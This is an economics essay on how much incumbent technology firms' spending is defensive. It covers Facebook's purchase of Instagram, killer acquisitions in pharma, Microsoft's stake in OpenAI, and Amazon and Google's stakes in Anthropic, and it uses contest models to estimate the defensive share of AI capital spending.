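By then Facebook also faced a new competitor in Instagram, a photo-sharing app launched in 2010. Instagram was made for phones, where Facebook's app was weak and earned almost nothing from advertising. In April 2012, Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion (Silberling, 2025, *Meta wins antitrust trial as judge denies that it's a monopoly*). The price was about equal to Facebook's profit for 2011.

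Congressional investigators later published emails about the motive. In February 2012 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told his finance chief that buying companies like Instagram would give Facebook a year or more to adopt their features before anyone else could match their scale. "What we're really buying is time," he wrote. Within the hour he wrote again to say he had not meant that Facebook would buy them to stop them from competing. The first email is strong evidence of a defensive motive. He may have sent the second because he had explained himself badly, or because he realized how the first would look.

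The FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, in 2020, arguing that it had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and later the messaging service WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025. He concluded in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Meta's apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta has no monopoly in this wider market. Only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook, and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram, goes to posts from friends. Most of the rest goes to the kind of short videos from strangers that TikTok made popular.

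The ruling left open whether Meta's purchase of Instagram was defensive and whether it harmed competition in 2012. The law that the FTC used applies only to current or imminent violations. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the judge therefore had to decide whether Meta has monopoly power now, regardless of whether it had such power in the past. He found that it does not, so he never had to decide whether buying Instagram was an illegal way to maintain a monopoly.

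Facebook removed one rival, but as in the patent models, newcomers could still enter the market by other routes. TikTok entered the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by the start of 2025.

It is hard to tell whether users gained from the sale. Instagram added many features and grew much larger with Facebook's money and engineers, but it was already growing fast. Kevin Systrom, its co-founder, testified in 2025 that Facebook had given Instagram too few staff and that Zuckerberg saw its growth as a threat to Facebook's own. If he is right, Instagram faced the same conflict between old and new businesses as IBM's PC group. But Systrom had left after disagreements with Zuckerberg, so he is not a neutral witness. Nothing in the trial record links the speed of the deal to carelessness in the product.

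### Buying a rival to shut it down

Facebook kept Instagram running, but an incumbent can also buy a rival project to end it. Suppose a company earns 100 from a drug, and a start-up needs to spend 20 more to finish a similar one. The new drug would earn the start-up 40 and reduce the incumbent's earnings to 50. If the incumbent owned both drugs, it would earn 110 in total, so it would rather stop the project than spend 20 to earn an extra 10. The project is worth 20 to the start-up after the remaining expense, and stopping it saves the incumbent 50, so both gain from a sale at any price between 20 and 50. Patients lose the second drug and any price cut it would have brought.

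*Killer acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for such deals in the drug industry, where outsiders can follow a project's development whoever owns it. The data cover more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies. Some acquired projects overlapped with one of the buyer's own drugs, meaning that both treated the same disease in the same way. According to Microeconomic Insights, these projects were almost 23 percent less likely to continue than similar acquired projects without an overlap.

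The difference was largest where the buyer had the most to protect, because it faced little competition or its patent had many years left. This pattern fits the theory better than the explanation that buyers simply pick bad projects. Cunningham and colleagues conservatively estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to end the project. They also found that such deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must report a merger to the competition authorities, which suggests that some buyers were avoiding attention.

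These percentages probably don't carry over to software. A drug company gains little from a second drug that does the same job, whereas Facebook could run two apps and sell advertising in both. When a software company closes a start-up's product, it has often bought the start-up to hire its engineers. Even in the drug industry, more than nine in ten acquisitions were not of this kind.

### What famous cases leave out

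In each contest, the incumbent could fund its response with profits from older products, so the new product did not need to make money soon. Microsoft could give away its browser while Netscape had to sell its own, and Google could support Android for years before it made money. Control of distribution also helped, but it was not enough by itself. Google promoted Google+ to its users as insistently as Microsoft had promoted Internet Explorer, but Google+ failed because people cared more about being where their friends were than about the software.

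The four episodes involve only three companies, all of which survived. Nokia and BlackBerry were also rich incumbents facing a threat, and they lost the phone market to Apple and Android. Studying only the survivors makes defensive investment look more effective than it is. Evidence from lawsuits is also skewed, because lawyers search millions of messages for the most aggressive ones, and nobody sues over a threat that a company sensibly ignored. Carelessness is also easier to see than care, since a flaw that a company catches before release seldom makes the news.

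These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because AI spending is so much larger. Microsoft spent $130 million a year developing and marketing Internet Explorer, less than 2 percent of the $7.8 billion it earned in fiscal 1999, and Google bought Android for very little. Even a small chance of losing the main business could justify spending those amounts, and the company could afford to be wrong. That reasoning is much weaker for AI data centers, which cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

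## Paying for a stake in the newcomer: Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2018, Microsoft executives argued by email over whether to keep giving OpenAI cheap computing power, and almost none of them saw a reason to. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and by January 2023 it had promised a total of $13 billion. The emails became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google and Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission with Microsoft's help.

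### From a troublesome customer to a $1 billion investment

OpenAI moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's in 2016 in return for a steep discount. According to GeekWire, whose reporters read more than 200 documents from the Musk case, Sam Altman asked Microsoft for far more computing in August 2017, to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud managers calculated that the deal would lose too much money, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable AI chips. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough.

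The emails only weakly support Sherwood News's conclusion that Microsoft invested to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Microsoft's cloud, but in the passage that Windows Central prints at length, he then doubts that OpenAI's goodwill is worth the price. Microsoft made no large investment until the following year, and by then Scott was worried about Google instead.

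Scott explained why in a June 2019 email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, published with Nadella's reply as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google language model, even with Google's design to copy. Google had had the model for at least six months by then. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were "getting scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this".

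In *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Confino (2024) credits this exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI, which probably overstates its role. Nadella already wanted what he was replying about, and an OpenAI memo from the same month set out the rights Microsoft would receive. Most of the email's four pages are also redacted, so Scott may have given other reasons.

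Fear of Google may not have made the investment defensive, either. Microsoft had little search profit to lose, so catching up with Google in search was closer to an attack than a defense. But Microsoft did have existing business to protect in office software, which competes with Gmail, and in cloud services, where poor AI could lose it customers. OpenAI had just created a company that capped investors' returns, and Hood wrote that if it succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money by selling it cloud services. Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI.

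The $1 billion bought exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a license to sell its technology. Because Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the investors' money, it also had an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. The investment equaled about 2 percent of Microsoft's operating income for the year, so, as with the browser in the 1990s, the company could afford to lose the money.

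### The fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz. The 2023 investment depended on OpenAI's revenue. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue in 2022 for Microsoft to keep investing. If Microsoft had only wanted protection from OpenAI's technology, it would have had less reason to care about OpenAI's sales.

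In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. Microsoft had grown powerful by supplying the IBM PC's operating system. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* treats the email as proof that Microsoft invested to survive. But IBM got into trouble by depending on a supplier, and investing in OpenAI made Microsoft more dependent on one. The email better explains why Microsoft asked in return for a license to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, which would stop OpenAI from doing to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM.

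Nadella described that dependence when he testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. Scarce computing power went to OpenAI instead of Microsoft's own AI teams. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he said, as GeekWire reported. The investment committed Microsoft to relying on a rival, whereas in the economic models a step that is costly to reverse usually commits a firm to fighting its rivals.

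### Would Microsoft have invested without the threat?

Musk's lawyer also showed Nadella a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had sent to the board in January 2023. It projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, with a footnote adding increases of 20 percent a year from 2025. If Microsoft expected a return close to that, it had reason to invest even without a threat to its older businesses from anyone's AI, and none of the money would count as defensive under the test.

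But the $92 billion may have been the most Microsoft could earn rather than a forecast. The agreement with OpenAI still capped Microsoft's return, and a figure that rises by exactly 20 percent a year looks more like a contract term than a sales prediction. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

If he meant that literally, Microsoft had an equal chance of receiving $92 billion or nothing, for an average of $46 billion. If the money arrived after ten years, it would be worth about $18 billion in 2023 at an interest rate of 10 percent, well above $13 billion. An investor who wanted 20 percent a year, a modest return for a risky start-up, would value it at only about $7 billion, although the increases in the footnote could make up the difference. The calculation leaves out the cloud revenue that Hood had thought more valuable and the harm done by leaving Microsoft's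 own researchers short of computing power.

The investment therefore looks reasonable as an ordinary bet, though a gain wasn't certain. Microsoft's board had grounds to expect a large gain, whereas people who buy insurance normally expect to lose a little on average. This counts against The Next Web's description of the investment as perhaps the largest financial hedge in corporate history. The memo is weaker evidence about the first $1 billion, which Microsoft invested more than three years before ChatGPT existed. Nadella said that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI at that stage. If so, Microsoft must have seen a reason to invest that they didn't. It may have wanted to protect its older businesses or gain a large customer for its cloud, or it may simply have judged OpenAI's prospects better.

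Later results don't settle the question because nobody knew them in advance, but they are striking. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter of 2026, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). (Some of this may be investors' money coming back as payment for computing.)

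OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict on May 18. The decision cleared Microsoft as well as OpenAI, but the court never ruled on anyone's motives. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. His lawyers had selected many of the exhibits to support his case, so the record probably makes Microsoft look more calculating than its full correspondence would.

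### How a minority stake works as insurance

A company that buys part of a newcomer gets some of the profit if the newcomer succeeds, and its older business is safer if the newcomer fails. But the newcomer can use the money to compete harder. The incumbent in the earlier example earns 120 a year if it alone has the new product. If an entrant has it instead, the incumbent earns 50 and the entrant earns 40. Suppose the entrant has a one-in-five chance of winning with its own savings, and a one-in-two chance with plenty of capital.

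A quarter of the shares brings the incumbent 10 a year if the entrant wins, which raises its income in that case from 50 to 60. Suppose a cloud contract and a license to use the entrant's technology are worth another 35, so it would earn 95. Before the cost of the investment, the incumbent's average yearly income would be:

| The incumbent's choice | If nobody else would fund the entrant | If another company would |
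|---|---|---|
| No deal | 106 | 85 |
| Shares only | 90 | 90 |
| Shares, cloud contract and license | 107.5 | 107.5 |

If the entrant has no other source of money, buying shares alone is a mistake because the incumbent strengthens a competitor and gets back only a small part of what it loses. The cloud contract and license barely make up for this. The deal is much more valuable when another company would fund the entrant anyway, since the incumbent will then face a strong competitor whatever it does and may as well profit from it. Fear of other investors can therefore lead an incumbent to fund its own challenger, just as fear of being second leads firms to adopt a technology early.

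In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft offered to hire them all, which it estimated would cost $25 billion. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst result would have been for them all to join Microsoft's competitors. Altman soon returned to OpenAI. During the talks over a new board, Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors.

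For years Microsoft's investment gave it only partial protection, because OpenAI's board could have cut it off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. Microsoft would have needed those models most at that point. A new agreement in October 2025 gave that decision to an independent panel and extended Microsoft's license to 2032 regardless of what the panel decided. The agreement also left Microsoft with 27 percent of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion at the price other investors were paying, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

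The companies loosened their ties again in April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI published, Microsoft keeps its license until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total that The Information reported as $38 billion. Microsoft's protection now depends less on controlling where OpenAI sells and more on its shares in OpenAI and its right to use the technology.

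### Google and Amazon in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have similarly protected themselves by investing in Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the terms from Anthropic's final prospectus. Om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) covers Microsoft's holding, using a company filing for the quarter to March 2026. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

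| Investor and newcomer | Money invested | Share held | Newcomer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $11.8 billion, of $13 billion promised | About 27% | $250 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion | About 5% | At least $38 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6% | At least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 |

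Amazon could own up to 23.6 percent of Anthropic by converting the rest of its loans into shares, but an ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents this for now. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that some of those loans convert at about $2.09 a share, compared with the $83 the public paid. Microsoft, Google and several chip companies have also bought Anthropic shares. The incumbents no longer back only one newcomer each, which makes sense if they are unsure which one will succeed.

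At the listing price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion, slightly more than the 2025 operating income of Google Services, the division that includes search. That is modest protection against losing many years of search profit. Anthropic also competes with Google mainly for business customers, so its success would not necessarily make up for search users lost to ChatGPT. The shares probably protect Google's cloud business better than its search business. If companies choose Anthropic's Claude models over Google's Gemini, Google still rents computers to Anthropic and takes a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud. Sales through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

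Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that help them compete. Lina Khan, who opened an official inquiry into such partnerships when she led the Federal Trade Commission, sees deep conflicts of interest in them.

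### Do these deals add a racer?

OpenAI began as an attempt to create a rival to Google. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He and Altman wanted to develop AI more safely than companies working for profit. OpenAI's lawyer did not dispute that Musk wanted a rival to Google, but said he really cared about winning the race with it.

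OpenAI needed something like Google's money to act as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI says its leaders had realized by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Musk had given $38 million in total. If Nadella is right that nobody else would fund OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft's investment turned a small laboratory into a serious competitor at least a few years sooner than otherwise. However, Nadella had an obvious interest in telling the court this, and Amazon and Google had both supplied OpenAI with computing before.

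Microsoft might also have spent the money on developing its own models, as Gates wanted. About as many companies would then have been in the race, but Scott thought Microsoft was years behind, so its own effort would probably have been slower than OpenAI's. At first, the deal mostly replaced a slower developer with a faster one. Microsoft has since released three models of its own that compete with OpenAI's, so the deal may have added a company to the race.

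Amazon and Google kept their own models, so their money for Anthropic more plainly supported an extra competitor. The terms encourage Anthropic to grow quickly, whereas buying it outright might have removed a rival. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

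The same investments should slightly reduce the incumbents' incentive to win. In the numerical example, the full deal cuts the incumbent's stake in winning from 70 to 25, because it would lose less if the newcomer won. Microsoft was willing to give OpenAI computing power that its own researchers wanted, which is consistent with this. Google and Amazon show no comparable restraint, perhaps because their investments protect too little of what they could lose. Now that Anthropic can raise $81.3 billion in a single public offering, an incumbent could no longer keep it out of the race by refusing to invest.

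## How much of the spending on frontier AI is defensive

The incumbents' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are small compared with what the same companies spend on their own data centers and chips. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the 2025 figures below from company filings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how spending plans for 2026 grew during the year.

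| Capital spending, $ billion | 2025 | 2026, planned in January | 2026, planned in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 65 | more than 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 360 | more than 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the year to June 2025, so its growth looks steeper than it was. The four companies together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that only Microsoft generated enough cash from its operations to cover its capital spending that quarter.

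These totals are a rough measure of spending on frontier AI. They include spending outside AI, since about 30 percent of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other parts of the company outside its cloud business. But they leave out much of what the companies have promised to pay later. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, and Meta will lease data centers from two projects that are expected to cost $41 billion and in which it owns only a fifth.

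No company breaks down its spending by motive. Meta attributes the growth in its 2026 spending to its Superintelligence Labs and its core business together. Alphabet gives a breakdown by type of equipment (about 65 percent servers and networking, 35 percent data centers). A breakdown by use would help, but it still wouldn't show how much spending is defensive, because that depends on what the company would have spent if its existing profits had been safe, which accounts don't record. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls the cloud companies' capital spending "partly defensive", which doesn't specify the share.

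### A contest with old profits at risk

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of the spending is defensive. In what economists call a contest, every firm pays whether or not it wins. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri modeled the race to artificial general intelligence this way, reasoning that the winner may take everything. In the most common version of the model, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends 60 against a rival's 40 has a 60 percent chance of winning.

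Suppose a firm has a stake of S and spends x, while its rival has a stake of T and spends y. What the firm can expect to gain by competing is:

S × x / (x + y) − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by y / (x + y)², so the firm keeps adding money until S × y / (x + y)² = 1. The rival does the same with its own stake, until T × x / (x + y)² = 1. Solving the two equations gives:

x = S²T / (S + T)² and y = ST² / (S + T)²

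Suppose an incumbent and an entrant would each gain 100 in new profit by winning, and the incumbent would also lose 100 of its existing profit if the entrant won. The incumbent then has 200 at stake and the entrant has 100.

| Who has old profit at risk | First firm spends | Second firm spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| The first firm only | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
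| Both firms | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A lone incumbent spends 44.4, compared with 25 if its old profit were safe, so 19.4, or 44 percent, of its spending is defensive. Total spending rises by less than 19.4 because the entrant, now likely to lose, spends slightly less. If both firms are incumbents, half of all the spending is defensive, and it gains them nothing, since each still wins half the time. More generally, when the competing firms are alike, the defensive share equals the old profit at risk divided by the sum of that profit and the new prize. If the old profit is half as large as the new prize, the share is a third, and if it is twice as large, the share is two thirds.

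*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a hypothetical person who controls the only AI company in the world and is certain that AI will transform the economy. This person would build slowly, wait for revenue and see how the equipment performs before buying more. The argument is persuasive, but it shows how much of the hurry comes from competition as a whole, which includes more than defence. In the contest, a firm without a rival needs to spend almost nothing. Ordinary rivalry over the new prize accounts for the first 25 of spending, and fear for the old profit accounts for the next 19.4.

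Adding more firms exposes a weakness in the model. If four incumbents and three entrants all compete for the same prize of 100, the formulas imply that the entrants give up once each incumbent has more than about 33 of old profit at risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not given up. The profits at risk may be small compared with the prize, but a more likely reason is that AI offers several prizes and a developer can win one without outspending everybody. The model is therefore more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

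### Excessive spending and defensive spending

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models a more elaborate contest. Firms compete over time for a few dominant positions and can use debt and stakes in one another to commit money early. Rungcharoenkitkul fits the model to company accounts and disclosed deals and finds that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, the amount that would be best for society. The figure rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that buyers purchase little more when the price falls. Extra capacity then presumably adds little to the industry's revenue, so more of each firm's gain comes from its rivals' sales.

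By these estimates, a third of the investment is excessive, or two thirds in the more pessimistic case. Neither number measures the defensive share. In the simple contest, two entrants with nothing to protect spend a total of 50 on a prize that one of them would have won anyway. None of this spending is defensive, but nearly all of it is wasteful if it only decides who wins. Defensive spending can also benefit society. If fear of ChatGPT made Google improve its search engine, users may have gained more than the improvement cost.

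How much the firms have wasted will depend on how AI turns out. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the same model to compare a future in which AI brings in the expected revenue with one in which it is half as productive. The more the firms have committed, the less the sector as a whole has left after paying for the investment, and in the second case it could lose money. Later events can't change how much the firms spent defensively, because that depends on what they feared when they approved the projects.

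### What executives say about spending too little

In July 2024, Sundar Pichai told investors that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. The Economist's *What are the threats to the $1 trillion artificial intelligence boom* took his remarks as a sign that the technology giants would not soon cut back. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, argued in October 2026 that a company has to invest ahead of time because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

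A firm with no existing profits to protect could also make such remarks, though people often quote them as admissions of a defensive motive. Suppose a data center costs 10 and will bring in 15 if demand for AI keeps growing. If demand disappoints, the firm can put the building and chips to other uses worth 7. It stands to gain 5 or lose 3, so it should build whenever the chance of growth is better than 37.5 percent. Underinvesting is the greater risk here even though nobody is threatening the firm.

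Pichai himself gave a reason of this kind, saying that Alphabet could use spare capacity elsewhere in the company. Mark Zuckerberg argued similarly on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" in case superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived within a few years. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power to improve its existing apps and advertising, and at worst would build more slowly for a while. Meta had some evidence that this fallback was worth having, since better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5 percent that quarter.

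Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly told the company's staff that he was "willing to go bankrupt rather than lose this race." The quotation is secondhand. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler AI Race* repeats it from the investor Gavin Baker, who recounted it on a podcast. If Page did say this, the remark fits better with a belief that winning would be enormously valuable than with a desire mainly to protect a profitable company.

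Executives also have a reason to present defensive spending as growth, because shareholders usually pay more for a growing company than for one defending its existing business. When Alphabet raised its spending plan in October 2025, Pichai said the company was investing "to meet customer demand", according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". I would expect them to say much the same whether a tenth of the money was defensive or half.

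### Contracts, and money that goes in a circle

Signed contracts are better evidence than speeches of why companies are spending. A cloud company has reason to build a data center that customers have already agreed to pay for, even if its older businesses are safe. Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Sales are also growing quickly. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 percent in the second quarter, and it rose even faster in the third.

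*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* gives a test for whether revenue on this scale could justify the building: each year, AI revenue has to cover depreciation, running costs and a return on the money invested. The middle of Alphabet's spending plan for 2026 is $200 billion. Using Fitzgerald's split between servers and data centers, and assuming that servers last six years, as Alphabet does, and data centers 20, depreciation on that amount would be about $25 billion a year. A 10 percent return adds $20 billion, for a total of $45 billion before running costs. Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $62 billion higher than a year earlier.

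Another year of such growth would therefore go a long way toward paying for everything Alphabet is building in 2026, including the part that serves search. But it would leave only $17 billion for electricity, staff and everything else, which may not be enough. If the servers last only three years, the cost before running costs rises to about $67 billion, more than the growth would cover. Still, Alphabet could plausibly have approved much of this spending for its cloud business even if its search business had been safe.

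Some of the demand comes from companies that the cloud firms have financed. In circular financing, a cloud company or chip maker buys shares in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying its computing power or chips for years ahead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the cloud company can profit twice, from the rising value of its stake and from the developer's cloud bills. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes the same money moving between a few firms and reappearing as demand. A contract funded by the incumbent is poor evidence that outsiders want the capacity.

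Investors' money returning to them as cloud spending accounts for less of Anthropic's commitments than people often assume. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $231 billion on their cloud services. Even if all the invested money came back to them, Anthropic would need to get more than three quarters of the promised amount from customers or other investors. A more serious doubt is whether Anthropic can pay, since its total commitments are eleven times what it raised in its public offering.

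The popular totals for circular deals, which run from $800 billion to $1.15 trillion, also need to be read with caution. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the deals by legal strength and finds that the totals combine signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent.

A genuine contract can still be partly defensive. If Google offers Anthropic a low price because it fears losing other cloud customers to Amazon, the discount protects Google's existing profits. Contracts therefore show that much of the construction could pay for itself, but the companies might still have charged more and built less without the threat to their existing profits.

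### What the share prices show

Share prices have lately fallen when companies announced more AI spending, though one might expect them to rise if shareholders thought the spending was worthwhile. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13 percent after its results of October 28, 2026, erasing about $500 billion of market value. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports falls of about 7 percent for Amazon and 10 percent for Meta, while Microsoft's shares barely moved.

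But Alphabet and Amazon had left their spending plans for 2026 unchanged, so investors must have been reacting at least partly to something else. Alphabet's search advertising grew at its slowest rate in five quarters. Sales at Amazon's online stores grew by only 2 percent, although the quarter no longer included its annual Prime Day sale. Microsoft had no similar disappointment, and revenue from Azure, its cloud service, rose 48 percent.

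A falling share price would not prove that the spending was a mistake. In the contest, an incumbent whose old profit is safe is worth 125 (its old 100, plus an even chance of another 100, minus the 25 it spends). When investors discover that a rival could take the old profit, the value drops to 88.9, even though the firm is spending the right amount. If it had kept spending 25 while the entrant spent 22.2, it would be worth only 80.9. The extra spending adds value, but investors learn of it and the threat at the same time, and the threat lowers the firm's value by more than the extra spending raises it.

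The fall in Meta's share price in October 2025 is a slightly clearer case, because the company had just said that its spending would grow much faster in 2026, and its revenue was up 26 percent. Even then, Newsday found that analysts were less worried than shareholders. The fall suggests that some investors expected a poor return on the extra spending, perhaps because it was defensive or because they thought Zuckerberg was too optimistic about superintelligence.

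### Apple, and the firms with nothing to defend

Apple's device business is also exposed to other companies' AI, but Apple spent about $13 billion on long-lived assets in its 2025 fiscal year, less than a tenth of what Amazon spent. Apple instead buys what it needs from others. It runs AI on Google's chips, according to Subhani, and in January 2026 it agreed to base a new version of its Siri assistant on Google's Gemini models.

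Having profits at risk is not enough to make a firm build on a huge scale. Apple may feel fairly safe because people need a phone to use ChatGPT on the move. It also has no cloud business through which to sell spare capacity, so overbuilding would be more expensive for it than for Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet. Apple's restraint fits the view that cloud demand explains more of the spending than defense does, but Meta's spending does not. Meta has no comparable cloud business and still plans to spend at least $135 billion this year. Depending on Apple's phones may have made it less willing to rent from other companies. With so few companies to compare, it is hard to say whether Apple or Meta is the exception.

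The entrants' spending is more informative. SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans up to $88 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though some of this is presumably for rockets and satellites. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so much of their spending on it appears in the incumbents' capital spending instead of their own. Firms with no existing profits to protect are evidently willing to pay for a large part of frontier AI. An incumbent whose existing profits were safe would probably want to spend heavily too.

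This comparison has its own weakness, because the incumbents supply some of the entrants' money, and an entrant spending other people's money may take more risk than an established company would. Still, the examples of SpaceX and Anthropic make it hard to conclude that most of the race depends on fear of losing existing profits.

### Belief and imitation

Another explanation is that the companies expect AI to transform the economy. Wachter and Wachter calculate how large a transformation would justify the spending. They assume that firms maximize their value and that the last dollar invested just breaks even. Under these assumptions, the spending projected for 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

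If part of the spending is defensive, the same data imply a smaller productivity gain. An incumbent counts the old profit it keeps as part of its return, but the economy produces nothing extra when Google keeps an advertiser it already had. In the simplest version of Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so if a sixth of the capital were defensive, the implied productivity factor would fall from 2.7 to about 2.25. An outsider can't tell from the spending alone which reading is right, because a firm would build large data centers if it strongly believed in the productivity gains or strongly feared losing its existing profit.

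Someone who expects AI to replace most office work will see both a larger potential profit from building it and a larger threat to Microsoft's software business. As that belief grows, total spending should rise, but the defensive share rises only if the threat grows faster than the potential profit.

It is harder to tell how much imitation is defensive. Sequoia Capital describes Microsoft and Amazon as escalating in response to each other, and Goswami calls heavy investment the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do. Matching a rival to keep existing cloud customers is defensive. But an executive may also copy a rival because it seems to know something, or because being wrong along with everybody else is better for a career than being wrong alone. Outsiders see the same sequence of announcements in each case. In October 2026 all four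 companies planned to spend more than they had planned in January, but this is weak evidence of defensive spending, especially since they also faced the same shortage of computing capacity.

### A range

A rough estimate starts with the $730 billion or so that the four companies plan to spend in 2026. They spent about $150 billion in 2022, which was nearly over when ChatGPT appeared. Treating that amount as ordinary business leaves $580 billion of new spending. Part of this is what outside customers and better advertising would have justified even if the old profits were safe. The rest is spending on the race itself. Under the contest's rule, the defensive share of that remainder is the old profit at risk divided by the whole stake.

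| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the new spending that would pay for itself anyway | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Spending left over for the race, $ billion | 116 | 232 | 406 |
| Old profit at risk, compared with the new prize | Half as large | Equal | Twice as large |
| Defensive share of the race spending | One third | One half | Two thirds |
| Defensive spending, $ billion | 39 | 116 | 271 |
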